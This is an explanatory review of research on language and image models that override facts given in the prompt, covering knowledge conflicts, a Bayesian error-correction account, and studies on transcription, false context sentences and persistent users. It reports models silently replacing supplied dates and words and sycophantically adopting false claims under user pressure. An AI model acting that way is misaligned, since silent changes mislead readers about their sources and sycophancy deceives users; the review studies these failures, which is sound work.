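# When Generative Models Override Facts Supplied by the User

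## What does it mean for a model to override what it was told?

Generative models learn patterns from large collections of text or images, then produce new text or images in response to a request, called a prompt. The prompt often contains facts, such as a date, a name or the number of objects in a picture. Sometimes the output contradicts those facts and instead matches what was common in the training data.

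In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, a study from Charles University in Prague, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) gave language models short data records and asked for sentences expressing them. One record deliberately gave 2013 as the year of the Battle of White Mountain, which was fought outside Prague in November 1620. The researchers told the models to use only the information in the record and to "Preserve all numbers, dates, and values exactly as given", but Meta's Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620. But across the study, false facts lowered the average score for accuracy to the record only slightly.

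The year 1620 came from the model's training. A model's parametric knowledge consists of the facts stored during training in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The context is everything the model receives for the task. Here that is the instructions and the record, but in other tasks it may be a conversation, a document or a photograph. When the context contradicts the parametric knowledge, researchers call this a knowledge conflict. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gives about the simplest example possible, a factual question that follows the sentence "The capital of France is London". A counterfactual input, like the record with the year 2013, is one made to contradict what a model has learned.

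Parametric knowledge is part of a model's prior, which is whatever the model treats as likely before it considers the particular input. A prior need not be a fact. For example, no training text states how many legs a dog in a new picture will have, but a model will still treat four as overwhelmingly likely. An override is an output that follows the prior when the task called for following the context. The override is silent if the output does not disclose the change.

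### Three kinds of supplied fact

The words "where the task called for" matter because neither the user's facts nor the model's should always take precedence. Some supplied facts are claims about the world, and these may be wrong. The user may misremember, or may have pasted in a document with an error. The model may also be wrong, since the world keeps changing after its training data end.

Other facts concern the user, such as their name and its spelling, their identity, or their beliefs, and the user is normally the best placed to know them. What is typical of people in general is poor evidence against what one person reports about themselves. A single sentence can make claims of both kinds. Someone who writes "I think the capital of France is London" makes a false claim about France and, presumably, a true one about what they think. A model can reject the claim about France without denying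 that the user believes it.

Users also supply stipulations, such as the conditions of a puzzle, the premise of a story or the content of a requested picture. A stipulation sets what is true rather than reporting it, so there is nothing to correct. For example, the boat in a puzzle holds everyone at once if that is one of the puzzle's conditions.

The same words can move from one kind to another when the task changes. If the Prague researchers had asked the model to check the record, 1620 would have been the right answer. They told it to express the record as it stood, which made the record's date a stipulation. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) tests this effect by holding the facts constant and varying the task. One of its passages attributes the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a massive dance party. The dance party is the correct answer if the task is to extract the passage's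 explanation, but the passage is a distraction if the task is to answer from stored knowledge. In other tasks, the model should report both views and explain the contradiction. Users seldom say which of these they want, so some cases will stay ambiguous however carefully one defines the terms.

### The range of responses

Following and overriding are not the only options. The table applies seven responses to the White Mountain record, with invented wording.

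| Response | Possible output |
|---|---|
| Follow | The Battle of White Mountain took place in 2013. |
| Follow, with a disclosed objection | The Battle of White Mountain took place in 2013. (Note: this date appears to be wrong.) |
| Correct openly | The record says 2013, but the Battle of White Mountain took place in 1620. |
| Soften | The Battle of White Mountain reportedly took place in 2013. |
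| Drop | The Battle of White Mountain took place. |
| Replace silently | The Battle of White Mountain took place in 1620. |
| Refuse | I can't write this sentence, because the date is wrong. |

A model can handle supplied facts in different ways on the same task. In the same experiment, Llama 4 Scout received 1848 as the release date of an album by the Czech singer Karel Kryl, and its output rejected the date as earlier than Kryl's birth. The prompt had asked only for the sentence, so this objection also violated the instructions, but a reader could at least see it.

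Researchers disagree on which responses are good. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, sort summaries of documents into eight types. They have no separate type for dropping a claim, but they add two types that the table lacks, for inserting labels such as "falsely" or "debunked" and for recasting the source as fiction or satire. They accept only a faithful summary, with or without a separate disclaimer, and count a correction worked into the summary as a failure even when the model discloses it. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, treat correction as a merit. Each standard seems reasonable for its own case. Someone reading a summary wants to know what the document says, while Luo and colleagues imagine a user who unknowingly supplies a document containing an error and will act on the result. Because the standards differ, failure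 rates from the two studies cannot be compared without checking what each counts as a failure.

Luo and colleagues also distinguish which source a model follows from whether it discloses that choice. A model may adopt a false claim from a document silently, or it may flag the conflict and adopt the claim anyway. Silence can therefore be a fault whether the model follows the context or overrides it.

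### Faithfulness, factuality and honesty

Faithfulness is the agreement of an output with the input it is meant to represent, whether or not that input is true. Factuality is the output's agreement with the world. Honesty is harder to define for a machine, but Anthropic tries to do so in the constitution it published for its Claude models. Anthropic asks Claude to sincerely assert only what it believes to be true and never to try to create a false impression, even with technically true statements. These rules exempt performative assertions, which both sides know are not first-person claims. They also allow Claude to answer within a framework that is clear from context, so it can explain what a tarot card means without endorsing tarot's predictive power.

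The White Mountain record shows that being faithful to the input, being true and not misleading the reader are separate properties. "The battle took place in 2013" is false but faithful to the record, and it deceives nobody who knows that the task was to put a record into words. "The battle took place in 1620" is true but unfaithful, and whether it misleads depends on the reader. Someone who uses the sentences to proofread the database will conclude that the database has 1620 and leave the error in place. "The record says 2013, but the battle took place in 1620" is true and gives the right impression of both the battle and the record, though it is still not the sentence that the instructions called for.

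The literature uses the word "faithfulness" loosely. Zahraei and colleagues define it as following the input or explicitly disclosing when one does not. OpenAI lists faithfulness to human intent first among five values for its models in its October 2026 announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Intent is broader than input, because a user who mistypes a date probably intends the right one, so a correction can serve the intent while departing from the words. OpenAI also sees a danger in that latitude. The new specification warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*).

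### How the models produce their output

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The network takes in all the text so far, meaning the context plus whatever output already exists, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one, appends it and runs the network again. If c is the context and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ are the output tokens, the probability of the whole output is

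p(y₁ | c) × p(y₂ | c, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | c, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Nothing in this procedure marks a date in the prompt as binding. The record makes "2013" more probable after the words "took place in", the training sentences about the battle make "1620" more probable, and a single calculation combines both influences. Kochelka and colleagues had the program take the most probable token at every step rather than draw one at random, so the token that led to 1620 had the higher probability at the point where the two years diverge.

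Many image generators are diffusion models, which work by removing noise. During training, developers add random noise to images in varying amounts, and the network learns to estimate that noise from the noisy image and its caption. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts part of the estimated noise, often over tens of steps, until a clean image remains. At every step, the estimate depends on both the prompt, which is encoded as numbers, and what the network has learned about how pictures look. If the prompt asks for a dog with five legs, it therefore competes with the influence of training images in which nearly every dog has four.

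Training usually has several stages. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token of existing text, and each prediction is followed by a slight change to the weights that makes the actual next token more probable. The model acquires most of its parametric knowledge at this stage. (A diffusion model learns the noise estimation just described instead.) Fine-tuning on examples then uses a much smaller set of requests paired with good answers to teach the model to respond to a request, where it might otherwise just continue the text. In preference training, people or a scoring model mark the better of two outputs for the same prompt, and training makes outputs like the better one more probable relative to the other. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns directly from such pairs, without a separate scoring model. Both later stages can strengthen a model's attention to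 the context, but they can also teach it to avoid certain content regardless of the context.

### Telling an override from an ordinary error

If a model receives the year 2013 and writes 2031, the output is unfaithful, but the model has swapped two digits and no prior favours 2031. The White Mountain sentence is much better evidence of an override, because the wrong year is the one that history books give. Luo and colleagues check for this in their multiple-choice tests by sorting answers into those that match the model's stored knowledge, those that match the document and those that match neither.

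Even an error in the direction of the prior can have a cause other than override. The model may lack the skill to comply. An image generator that cannot count will often draw four legs when the prompt says five, because it usually draws four. The model may also be following an instruction that the user cannot see. In an example from an earlier edition of OpenAI's specification (OpenAI, 2025), a developer has told the assistant to use only metric units, and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. If the assistant replies in kilometres without comment, it seems to have ignored the question, although it obeyed the developer. The specification counts that reply as a violation and calls for a brief mention of the conflict. Finally, a safety rule may lead a model to soften or refuse a claim because of its subject, regardless of how likely the claim is.

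A test therefore needs a matched input, alike in everything except that the prior and the context agree. Zahraei and colleagues wrote 940 pairs of documents on this plan. Both members of a pair use the same template, which presents a claim as the conclusion of a large study, and only the claim differs: one version confirms what the models have learned and the other opposes it. Their measure, the FaithGap, is a subtraction:

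FaithGap = faithfulness rate on confirming documents − faithfulness rate on opposing documents.

For example, if a model summarised 95% of the confirming documents faithfully and 70% of the opposing ones, the gap would be 25 percentage points. The 5% failure rate on confirming documents roughly indicates how often the model fails for ordinary reasons. A general weakness in summarising, or a hidden instruction about format, should affect both versions and largely cancel out. A safety rule will not cancel out, because it may apply to only one of the two claims, so the collection also includes arithmetic and harmless factual alterations, where safety is irrelevant.

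When the prior and the context agree, a model can answer correctly without reading the context, so the agreeing version is easier than a neutral one would be. Part of the gap found by subtraction may therefore come from losing this help rather than from the model resisting the input. Inputs on which the model has no prior can separate these two causes. Kochelka and colleagues created such inputs by filling their records with invented people and places, though unfamiliar names may cause other difficulties.

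Researchers also have to establish that the model holds the contrary knowledge. Sun and colleagues count a fact as known only if the model gives the same answer under every rewording of the question and rejects the alternatives. Luo and colleagues kept a question only if every model they tested answered it correctly at least 80% of the time without a document, which left 86 of the 150 sampled questions. One right answer would not be enough, because a model's answer may change even when the user supplies no contrary fact. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes conflict with the context from conflict within the model's memory, where contradictory training data make its answers unstable.

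A model can also change its answer without following the context. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) gives the example of a model that can name the director of *The Dark Knight* but is shown an unrelated passage about medieval poetry before the question. It cites experiments by Cheng and colleagues (2024) in which six language models abandoned their trained answer in more than 60% of such cases, whether or not the passage was relevant. Any study that counts abandoned answers as deference to the user therefore also needs a control with an irrelevant passage.

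## Why would a model trained on prediction change an unlikely fact?

Language models learn from text that is full of mistakes, because people mistype, misremember and copy from the wrong line. An unlikely statement is therefore evidence both that the unlikely thing is true and that the writer made a mistake. A model has to weigh these possibilities to predict text well, because they lead to different continuations. For example, if a news story misspells a name once, the rest of the story will probably spell it correctly, so pretraining makes the correct spelling more probable at later mentions.

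This is the error-correction account of overriding, and a small example with invented numbers shows how it works. Suppose 10,000 people each write down a first name. Of these, 9,900 mean "Michael" and 100 mean the rarer spelling "Micheal". Suppose also that 2% of the people who mean "Michael" swap the two vowels by accident, and that nobody who means "Micheal" slips. The rare spelling then appears 298 times, 100 times on purpose and 198 times by accident. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result as a fraction:

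P(meant rare | wrote rare) = (0.01 × 1) / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 0.34.

A reader who sees "Micheal" should therefore guess that the writer meant "Michael", and will be right about two times in three. If only 0.1% of people make the slip, the accidental misspellings fall to about 10, and the probability that the writer meant the rare spelling rises to about 91%. The best guess changes even though the name on the page and the prior stay the same. It switches when the slip is about as common as the rare spelling, which here is roughly 1%.

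If another name were twice as probable as the one the user supplied, a program that always picks the most probable token would change the name every time. Preference training may similarly turn a model's tendency to make such changes into a consistent behavior.

Psychologists use the same formula to explain how people understand imperfect speech and writing. *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia* describes comprehension as inferring the intended sentence from the perceived one, an idea that goes back to Claude Shannon's theory of communication. People who read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" often conclude that the daughter received the candle, as if "to" had dropped out.

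If models have learned something like this, they should override a fact more often when it is rare or when a common slip could have produced it. They should also override more facts in a document that contains other errors, since those errors suggest a careless writer. But the model needs a likelier original to restore. A string of random letters, for example, is very improbable but doesn't suggest any particular word to replace it.

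### Early evidence from ciphers and quotations

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, reached a related prediction from the same rule. A language model looks for the output with the highest P(output | input), which by Bayes' rule is the output that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output).

In a task with only one right answer, the first factor alone should determine the output. But a trained network only approximates that factor, so several outputs remain possible, and the second factor favours those that are more common in text.

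McCoy and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have more difficulty when the correct answer is an improbable sentence. One task was to decode a cipher that shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet. They took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some of the words with improbable ones of the same length, and then shuffled the result to make even less probable sentences. The decoding procedure is the same for every sentence, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of the high-probability sentences correctly and 13% of the low-probability ones. One wrong decoding changed the odd name "Annathon" to "Annabeth". When the task was to reverse the order of words, GPT-4's accuracy was 97% for probable answers and 53% for improbable ones. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that improbable answers are harder for these models, not that the models cannot produce them, and their prompts did not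 ask the models to work step by step.

The same group then tested a preview of o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), o1 did much better than its predecessors on many of the tasks, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable. McCoy and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The written reasoning is itself generated text, so it may favor probable wording, or the model may choose between lines of reasoning partly by how plausible their answers look.

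These experiments clearly show that the prior influences the model's output, but they support only part of the error-correction account. The enciphered sentences contained no typing mistakes. The uncertainty came from the model's own imperfect decoding, so the results do not show that models have learned how often writers make mistakes.

*Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) tested the December 2022 version of ChatGPT on implausible sentences by asking it who received what. When a missing "to" would explain the oddity, ChatGPT chose the sensible reading over the literal one 92% of the time. It did so less often when the explanation would be an extra "to", as in "The mother gave the daughter to the candle". People show the same difference, probably because they expect dropped words to be more common than added ones. However, the experiment used only 20 items, and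 Vicuna, an open model, did not show the pattern.

The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, produced tests with even less room for misunderstanding. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, describe three that bear on supplied facts:

- Resisting Correction asks the model to repeat a sentence that contains a small oddity, such as "prios" for "priors".
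- Memo Trap asks for a quotation with a changed ending, for example one that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy".
- Redefine gives a familiar symbol a new meaning. One item sets π to 462 and asks for its first digit, which is now 4.

Human checkers agreed with the expected answers on every example they saw. Small models usually repeated the unusual word correctly, and larger ones failed more often. The largest model in every series did worse on Redefine than the smallest. GPT-4 scored below chance on Memo Trap. Training models to follow instructions did not reliably help, and in two series it made performance on Resisting Correction fall more steeply as models got larger.

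Resisting Correction fits the error-correction account closely, because a model that has learned more about language is better at recognising what the writer of "prios" must have meant. Memo Trap fits less well, because nobody writes "heavy" for "fonder" by accident and the prompt contains an explicit instruction to write "heavy". McKenzie and colleagues suggest a broader explanation for both results, that larger models relied more on what they had memorised and less on the prompt.

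*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested larger models and found that the decline reversed on six of the contest's eleven tasks. With one worked example in the prompt, performance either recovered or stayed flat on all eleven. The contest results are therefore a poor guide to current models, which need to be tested separately.

### Tests on models of 2025 and 2026

In the best recent test, *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026), Lee, Ak and colleagues asked 15 systems to transcribe images of 1,455 pages of English, Chinese and Korean text. They had altered about 5% of the characters by scrambling the inner letters of some words, replacing letters in others with look-alikes, and turning others into random letters. The print was clearly legible, so a system that relied on the image had no need to guess.

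In a separate experiment, one model, Qwen3-VL-4B, had to read a single highlighted word on each of 500 English pages. It restored the original word in 4.9% of scrambled cases and 6.0% of look-alike cases, but never when the letters were random. This is what the account predicts, since only the near misses resemble a particular word. Overrides were still the exception. The model copied 69% of the scrambled words exactly, and most of its other errors were close misreadings.

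When a model replaces a scrambled word with a real one, it can choose the wrong word. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026), the model DeepSeek-OCR read a printed "ayreadl" as "already", which was the original word, but read "eepetadr", a scramble of "repeated", as "expected". Because "expected" is an ordinary English word, a proofreader would have no reason to suspect that it was neither on the page nor in the source.

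Systems varied widely in how often they restored scrambled words to the originals. olmOCR-2-7B, a model specialised in reading documents, copied most scrambled words correctly but restored about 3% of them, which accounted for 59% of its errors. Google's Gemini 3 Flash restored none. Lee and colleagues attribute the differences between types of system to the strength of their language priors, but Gemini 3 Flash presumably has a stronger prior than the small models that restored many words. A strong prior therefore need not make a model override what it is shown, at least when the evidence in the image is clear.

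Lee and colleagues also told two of the models that the page might contain typos and that they should not correct them. A system that really worked out what the writer meant should then have no reason to correct anything. The instruction reduced the extra errors by roughly 30–50%. Some of the remaining errors were probably ordinary misreading, since random letters also caused extra errors even though there was no word to restore.

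It is harder to establish whether an untidy input leads to more overriding. On the altered pages, Qwen3-VL-4B made up to 7.3 times as many errors on the unaltered words. General disruption seems a better explanation for this than reduced trust in a careless writer, because those words were already plausible and needed no correction.

Emura and Sugawara (2026) test this more directly in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*. They used sentences such as "The cocktail blended the bartender" and asked whether the bartender blended the cocktail. They then broke up the sentences with arithmetic. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 generally relied more on plausibility when the arithmetic was present, even when instructed in the prompt to ignore it. This fits the prediction about untidy inputs.

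GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini, by contrast, leaned further toward the plausible reading mainly when they also had to solve the sums, although o3-mini and o4-mini stayed close to 100% accuracy throughout. The text was equally untidy whether or not they had to solve anything, so their judgment of the writer's carelessness cannot explain the change. As with the ciphers, models seem to give the prior more weight when their own processing becomes less reliable.

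Wildly false facts make a poor test of the account. The small effect that Kochelka and colleagues measured, 0.05 points on a five-point scale, came from records in which they had replaced names and dates with random ones. Hardly anyone would write that the Battle of White Mountain took place in 2013, either on purpose or by accident. The calculation therefore compares two tiny probabilities, and either could be larger.

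Some copying errors may instead happen because models lose their place in the text. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy strings made of two symbols, such as 0 and 1. All three failed on a substantial fraction, and accuracy on longer strings often fell well below 50%. They did worse on strings with more repetition. Wen and colleagues argue that the models find their place by matching the last few symbols against the input, so they lose it in repeated stretches. When the researchers changed how small networks encode position, those networks perfectly copied strings hundreds of times longer than those in training. Lee and colleagues count errors that restore the original word separately, to avoid confusing such failures with corrections.

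### Does the network compute this sum?

The account explains why overriding would be useful for predicting text, and so why training could produce it. It does not show that a network stores a prior and a slip rate and multiplies them, and McCoy and colleagues explicitly disclaim that reading of their own derivation. The mechanism is also uncertain in people. *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* describes it as well established that people read implausible sentences non-literally, but says researchers still dispute whether the error arises while people interpret the sentence or afterwards, when they answer the question.

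One of Lee and colleagues' results counts against the idea that a model literally calculates how likely a slip is. Qwen3-VL-4B restored 10% of scrambled six-letter words but none with eight letters or more. Such a calculation should favor restoring long words at least as often, because they are usually easier to identify (few other words contain the same letters) and the writer is no more likely to have meant the jumble. Of the 20 scrambled words the model restored, 19 were in the quarter of cases where scrambling had changed the model's internal representation of the word least. This looks more like matching to the nearest familiar pattern than weighing slip rates, though the result comes from a single small model.

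Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, identified components of language models that become especially active when the input contains typos and that help to fix them. These components also help the models understand ordinary text. Correction may therefore be part of how the models read in general, which would make it hard to remove without doing other damage.

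### Population frequencies and individual people

Even if a network did compute the sum correctly, the result would not always justify an override. Changing all of the 298 appearances of "Micheal" to "Michael" would fix 198 mistakes and create 100 new ones. This would reduce the total number of errors, but everyone who really spells their name "Micheal" would get the wrong name.

The example's 2% slip rate is also too high for most of these people. It might describe strangers copying names from a list, but people seldom misspell their own. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026), a mathematical model of conversation, allows for this by making both the slip rate and the prior depend on who is speaking. If a user introducing himself has a slip rate of 0.1%, "Micheal" is probably right, as the earlier calculation showed. Even at a 2% slip rate, a user who writes "Micheal" twice has a 96%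 chance of meaning it, if slips are independent. A model that keeps changing the name after that is misapplying the error-correction logic.

Stipulations are an even clearer case. A user who sets π to 462 could have mistyped the number, but the millions of documents that give π as 3.14 are not evidence of a typo.

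## How often do language models reject facts in the prompt?

Two early studies seem to contradict each other. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) found that models often kept the answer from their training when a passage contradicted it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* puts their overall rate at about 47% across seven models. But *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT accepted contradicting evidence about 96% of the time. The models in both studies are long out of date, but the reasons for the gap still matter when interpreting newer results.

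### Swapped names and fluent passages

Longpre and colleagues started with passages that answered a question and replaced every mention of the answer with another name. In one altered passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan in April 1917. When they asked whom the country fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany. They measured this tendency with a memorisation ratio:

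memorisation ratio = original answers / (original answers + substituted answers).

Answers that match neither name drop out of the calculation.

Most of the tests used versions of T5, an early Google language model, fine-tuned to answer questions from a passage. The ratio depended strongly on whether the model had seen the question during fine-tuning, and it also varied with model size, which a single average such as 47% doesn't show. It was 29.5% for the training questions but only 1.5% for new questions whose answers had never appeared in the training set. On the training questions, it rose from under 15% in the smallest model to at least 50% in the largest.

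The fine-tuning also seems to have taught the models to neglect the passage. When Longpre and colleagues trained them on less relevant passages, which often lacked the answer, the models relied more on memory. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), models that received several passages per question during training kept the memorised answer less than 3.6% of the time on one set of questions and less than 8.5% on another.

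Xie and colleagues suspected that swapping names made the passages incoherent. When they showed ChatGPT the sentence "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", it still answered that the capital was Washington, D.C. The mention of the monument was still a clue to the original answer. They therefore had ChatGPT write complete passages supporting different answers to questions from PopQA, a dataset about people, places and creative works. With one such passage in the prompt, ChatGPT kept its trained answer only 3.7% of the time, GPT-4 8.9% and Google's PaLM 2 15.8%, excluding replies of "uncertain".

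The same models kept their trained answers much more often when Xie and colleagues only swapped names, so coherence probably explains much of the gap between the two studies. The new passages were also more insistent. One cites the French government's website as evidence that Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France.

When the prompt contained one passage supporting the answer GPT-4 had learned in training and one supporting a different answer, GPT-4 chose the learned answer about 65% of the time. It still did so half the time when two passages contradicted that answer and only one supported it.

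Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, varied how wrong the supplied fact was. They collected 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, sports records and dates, each with a document containing the answer, and then altered that answer. They multiplied doses by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moved years by up to a century. Names received slight, significant or comical changes, so Bob Green might become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface. Models accepted the altered value less often when it lay further from their own answer or when they had given their own answer a high probability.

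This looks like the reverse of the pattern for misspelled words, where a model corrected slight misspellings but left random letters alone. The likely reason is that a slightly wrong dose is still believable, whereas a slightly misspelled word is usually not a word.

*ClashEval*, by Wu and colleagues, counts rejecting a false value as a success, whereas Longpre and colleagues count it as a failure. Anthropic's Claude Opus did best by the *ClashEval* standard. It adopted the document's false value in 31% of the cases where it had been right without the document, compared with 61% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. When only the document was right, both models adopted its value about 90% of the time. Claude Opus was therefore better at telling good documents from bad ones, not just less willing to use documents.

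### One contradicting sentence

*Three Regimes* gives figures for newer models. Its author, an independent researcher, selected 450 PopQA questions, 150 at each of three levels of popularity, measured by monthly Wikipedia page views. Each question came with a false sentence that named another entity of the same type, such as the wrong director for a film.

Five models answered the questions under four conditions. In the first, the baseline, they saw only the question. In the second, the false sentence came just before the question. The third added, in the same message, a reminder of the model's baseline answer. The fourth was a two-turn conversation in which the model's own answer appeared as its earlier reply, and the user then wrote that a new source disagreed, followed by the false sentence and the question. These tests took 8,970 model calls, and a later experiment on task wording brought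 the total to 9,970.

The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model adopted the false answer. The last three columns come from the two-turn conversation.

| Model | Sentence alone | After its own answer | Obscure subjects | Popular subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 94.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 94.5 |
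| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 64.4 | 43.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 84.6 | 53.8 |

The models nearly always accepted a single unsupported sentence when it stood alone. The subject's popularity made little difference in that condition, except for Llama 4 Maverick, which accepted 95% of the false sentences about obscure subjects and 72% of those about popular ones. When the conversation also included the model's own answer, four of the five models accepted the sentence less often, and popularity clearly mattered for those four. DeepSeek V3 had a low acceptance rate, but in 25.5% of cases it gave neither the sentence's answer nor its own, often by hedging.

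Reminding GPT-5.5 of its answer within a single message had almost no effect, since it still accepted 98.2% of the false sentences. The author concludes that a real conflict arises only when the model gave the answer in an earlier turn. But the two-turn version also added the words "New source disagrees", which the single message lacked. Some of the drop may come from that phrase, because it signals that the claim is disputed.

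The paper's discussion of safety gives 94.6% as GPT-5.5's acceptance rate for well-known facts in the two-turn conversation. In the paper's results, 94.6% is the rate for obscure subjects, and the rate for popular ones is 71.0%. The model is therefore less easily misled about famous films than the discussion suggests, though it still accepts most of the false claims.

Several other limits affect how far these numbers generalise. Most of the questions concern creative works, such as who directed a film or wrote a book. The scoring program looked for names in the output and ignored words shorter than six letters, so it could miss a short surname. Finding a name also doesn't show whether the model endorsed it or mentioned it while objecting.

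A more serious problem is that the models often could not answer correctly even when they were given no false sentence. Their accuracy in that case ranged from 40% for DeepSeek V3 to 62% for GPT-5.5. If a model could not answer correctly to begin with, accepting a false sentence does not mean it gave up a correct answer. Models are probably more accurate on popular subjects, so the effect of popularity may partly reflect whether the model could answer correctly without the false sentence. The main analysis did not control for this. In the single-message condition, Llama 4 Maverick accepted 83% of false sentences when its first answer had been wrong and 57% when it had been right. For GPT-5.5, the two rates were practically equal.

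### Changing the task

The same author then gave the models 100 questions with different instructions. When told to use only the document, all five models adopted the false answer almost every time. When told to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 adopted it 6% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 12%. Llama 4 Maverick still adopted it 51% of the time and DeepSeek V3 71%.

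Someone who puts a sentence in front of a question usually wants the model to use it. Without instructions, models that accept the sentence may be making a reasonable guess about the task. A high acceptance rate for a lone sentence therefore does not show that a model cannot recall its own answer.

Sun and colleagues compared tasks more systematically, in six models that included GPT-5.2. When the task was to copy the relevant sentence from a passage, it made little difference whether the passage contradicted the model's knowledge. But when the task was to answer a question using only the passage, every model did worse if there was a contradiction. GPT-5.2's score fell by about 31 percentage points when the contradicting passage was implausible. This is an override in the strict sense, because the models were told which source to use.

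*Three Regimes* found almost perfect compliance with a similar instruction, probably because its test was easier. Its document was one sentence that stated the answer outright. Sun and colleagues used longer passages, and their questions often required paraphrasing or inference, which gives the model's own knowledge more room to influence the answer.

Sun and colleagues also found the opposite failure, in which models relied on a passage they had been told to ignore. GPT-5.2 gave its own answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with that answer, 33.7% when the passage made a plausible contrary claim, and 71.8% when the contrary claim was implausible. The questions came from collections in which more than one answer is acceptable, and the plausible passages presented a real alternative, so the 33.7% figure does not mean that GPT-5.2 gave up settled facts two times out of three.

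Sun and colleagues also repeated the contradicting passage several times in the prompt. This helped the models on tasks that required the passage, without distracting them much on tasks that required their own knowledge. Explaining the contradiction, rather than repeating the passage, also helped when the models needed the passage but did more harm when they were supposed to ignore it. Repeating an unusual fact may therefore work about as well for a user as arguing for it.

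Models can become more likely to reject a supplied fact as the prompt gets longer. In *Harnessing the Unseen*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) gave two small open models a passage that contradicted their trained answer and padded it with irrelevant text. The models gave the trained answer more often as the padding grew. For Llama 3.1 8B, which was tested with up to about 120,000 tokens, the gap in accuracy between agreeing and contradicting passages reached 10 points. In the 2022 study, however, adding passages relevant to the question made the models rely less on memory.

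### Users and documents

The studies so far mostly present facts as text from a document or an unnamed source, but users often assert facts themselves. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether the source matters in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*. They gave 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families multiple-choice questions on common sense and arithmetic. Each prompt contained a claim from the user, a claim from a document, both or neither, and each claim could be right or wrong.

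They then estimated how much a correct claim from each source multiplied the odds of a right answer, and divided one by the other:

user–document ratio = multiplier for a correct user claim / multiplier for a correct document claim.

A ratio below 1 means the document had more influence. The ratio was below 1 in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set (72%). The average was 0.895, so the difference was usually modest. The difference almost disappeared when the claims were worded naturally to suit the question, rather than produced by filling the answer into a template.

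Training after pretraining seems to increase models' preference for documents over the user. In the Llama family, the average ratio was 1.19 for models with only pretraining, meaning the user had more influence, and 0.85 for versions trained to follow instructions. Li and colleagues suggest that later training may reward reliance on authoritative sources, but they did not test this.

Most of the models were poor at judging whether a claim was right. Models that started with the right answer kept it only 41% of the time when the user contradicted it and 31% when a document did. Models that started with a wrong answer accepted a correct claim from either source nearly 90% of the time. The prompt asked for a single letter, so a model could not give the claimed answer and also say it was wrong.

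Fine-tuning on a mixture of right and wrong claims made the models more selective, but they also rejected more valid corrections. Qwen3-8B's rate of keeping a right answer rose from 18% to 67%, while its rate of accepting a valid correction fell from 92% to 65%, which makes the fine-tuned model less useful to a user who is usually right.

A persistent user can get a model to accept a false claim even after it has answered correctly. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) tested eight small open models on questions that each model had answered correctly in two different wordings. A simulated user contradicted the model, confidently asserted a particular false answer, repeated it and finally appealed to authority. The models adopted the false answer in 52% to 96% of cases. Within the Qwen 3.5 family, the larger models gave in less often.

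A model that has adopted a false answer can often still produce the correct one. Dutta and colleagues took 46 cases in which Llama 3.2 3B had adopted the false answer and asked the original question again. The model answered correctly in 16 cases with the full conversation in the prompt, and in 42 when they replaced the conversation with the original question and a neutral acknowledgement. Much of this acceptance therefore looks like sycophancy (agreeing with a user against the evidence to please them) rather than a considered judgment that the user's fact was better.

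### When the judge has its own prior

Researchers can score a name or a multiple-choice answer automatically, but whole sentences are harder to score, so they often ask another language model to judge whether the text is faithful to its source. The judge also has knowledge from its own training, so it may mark a sentence as wrong because it is false, even though it matches the source.

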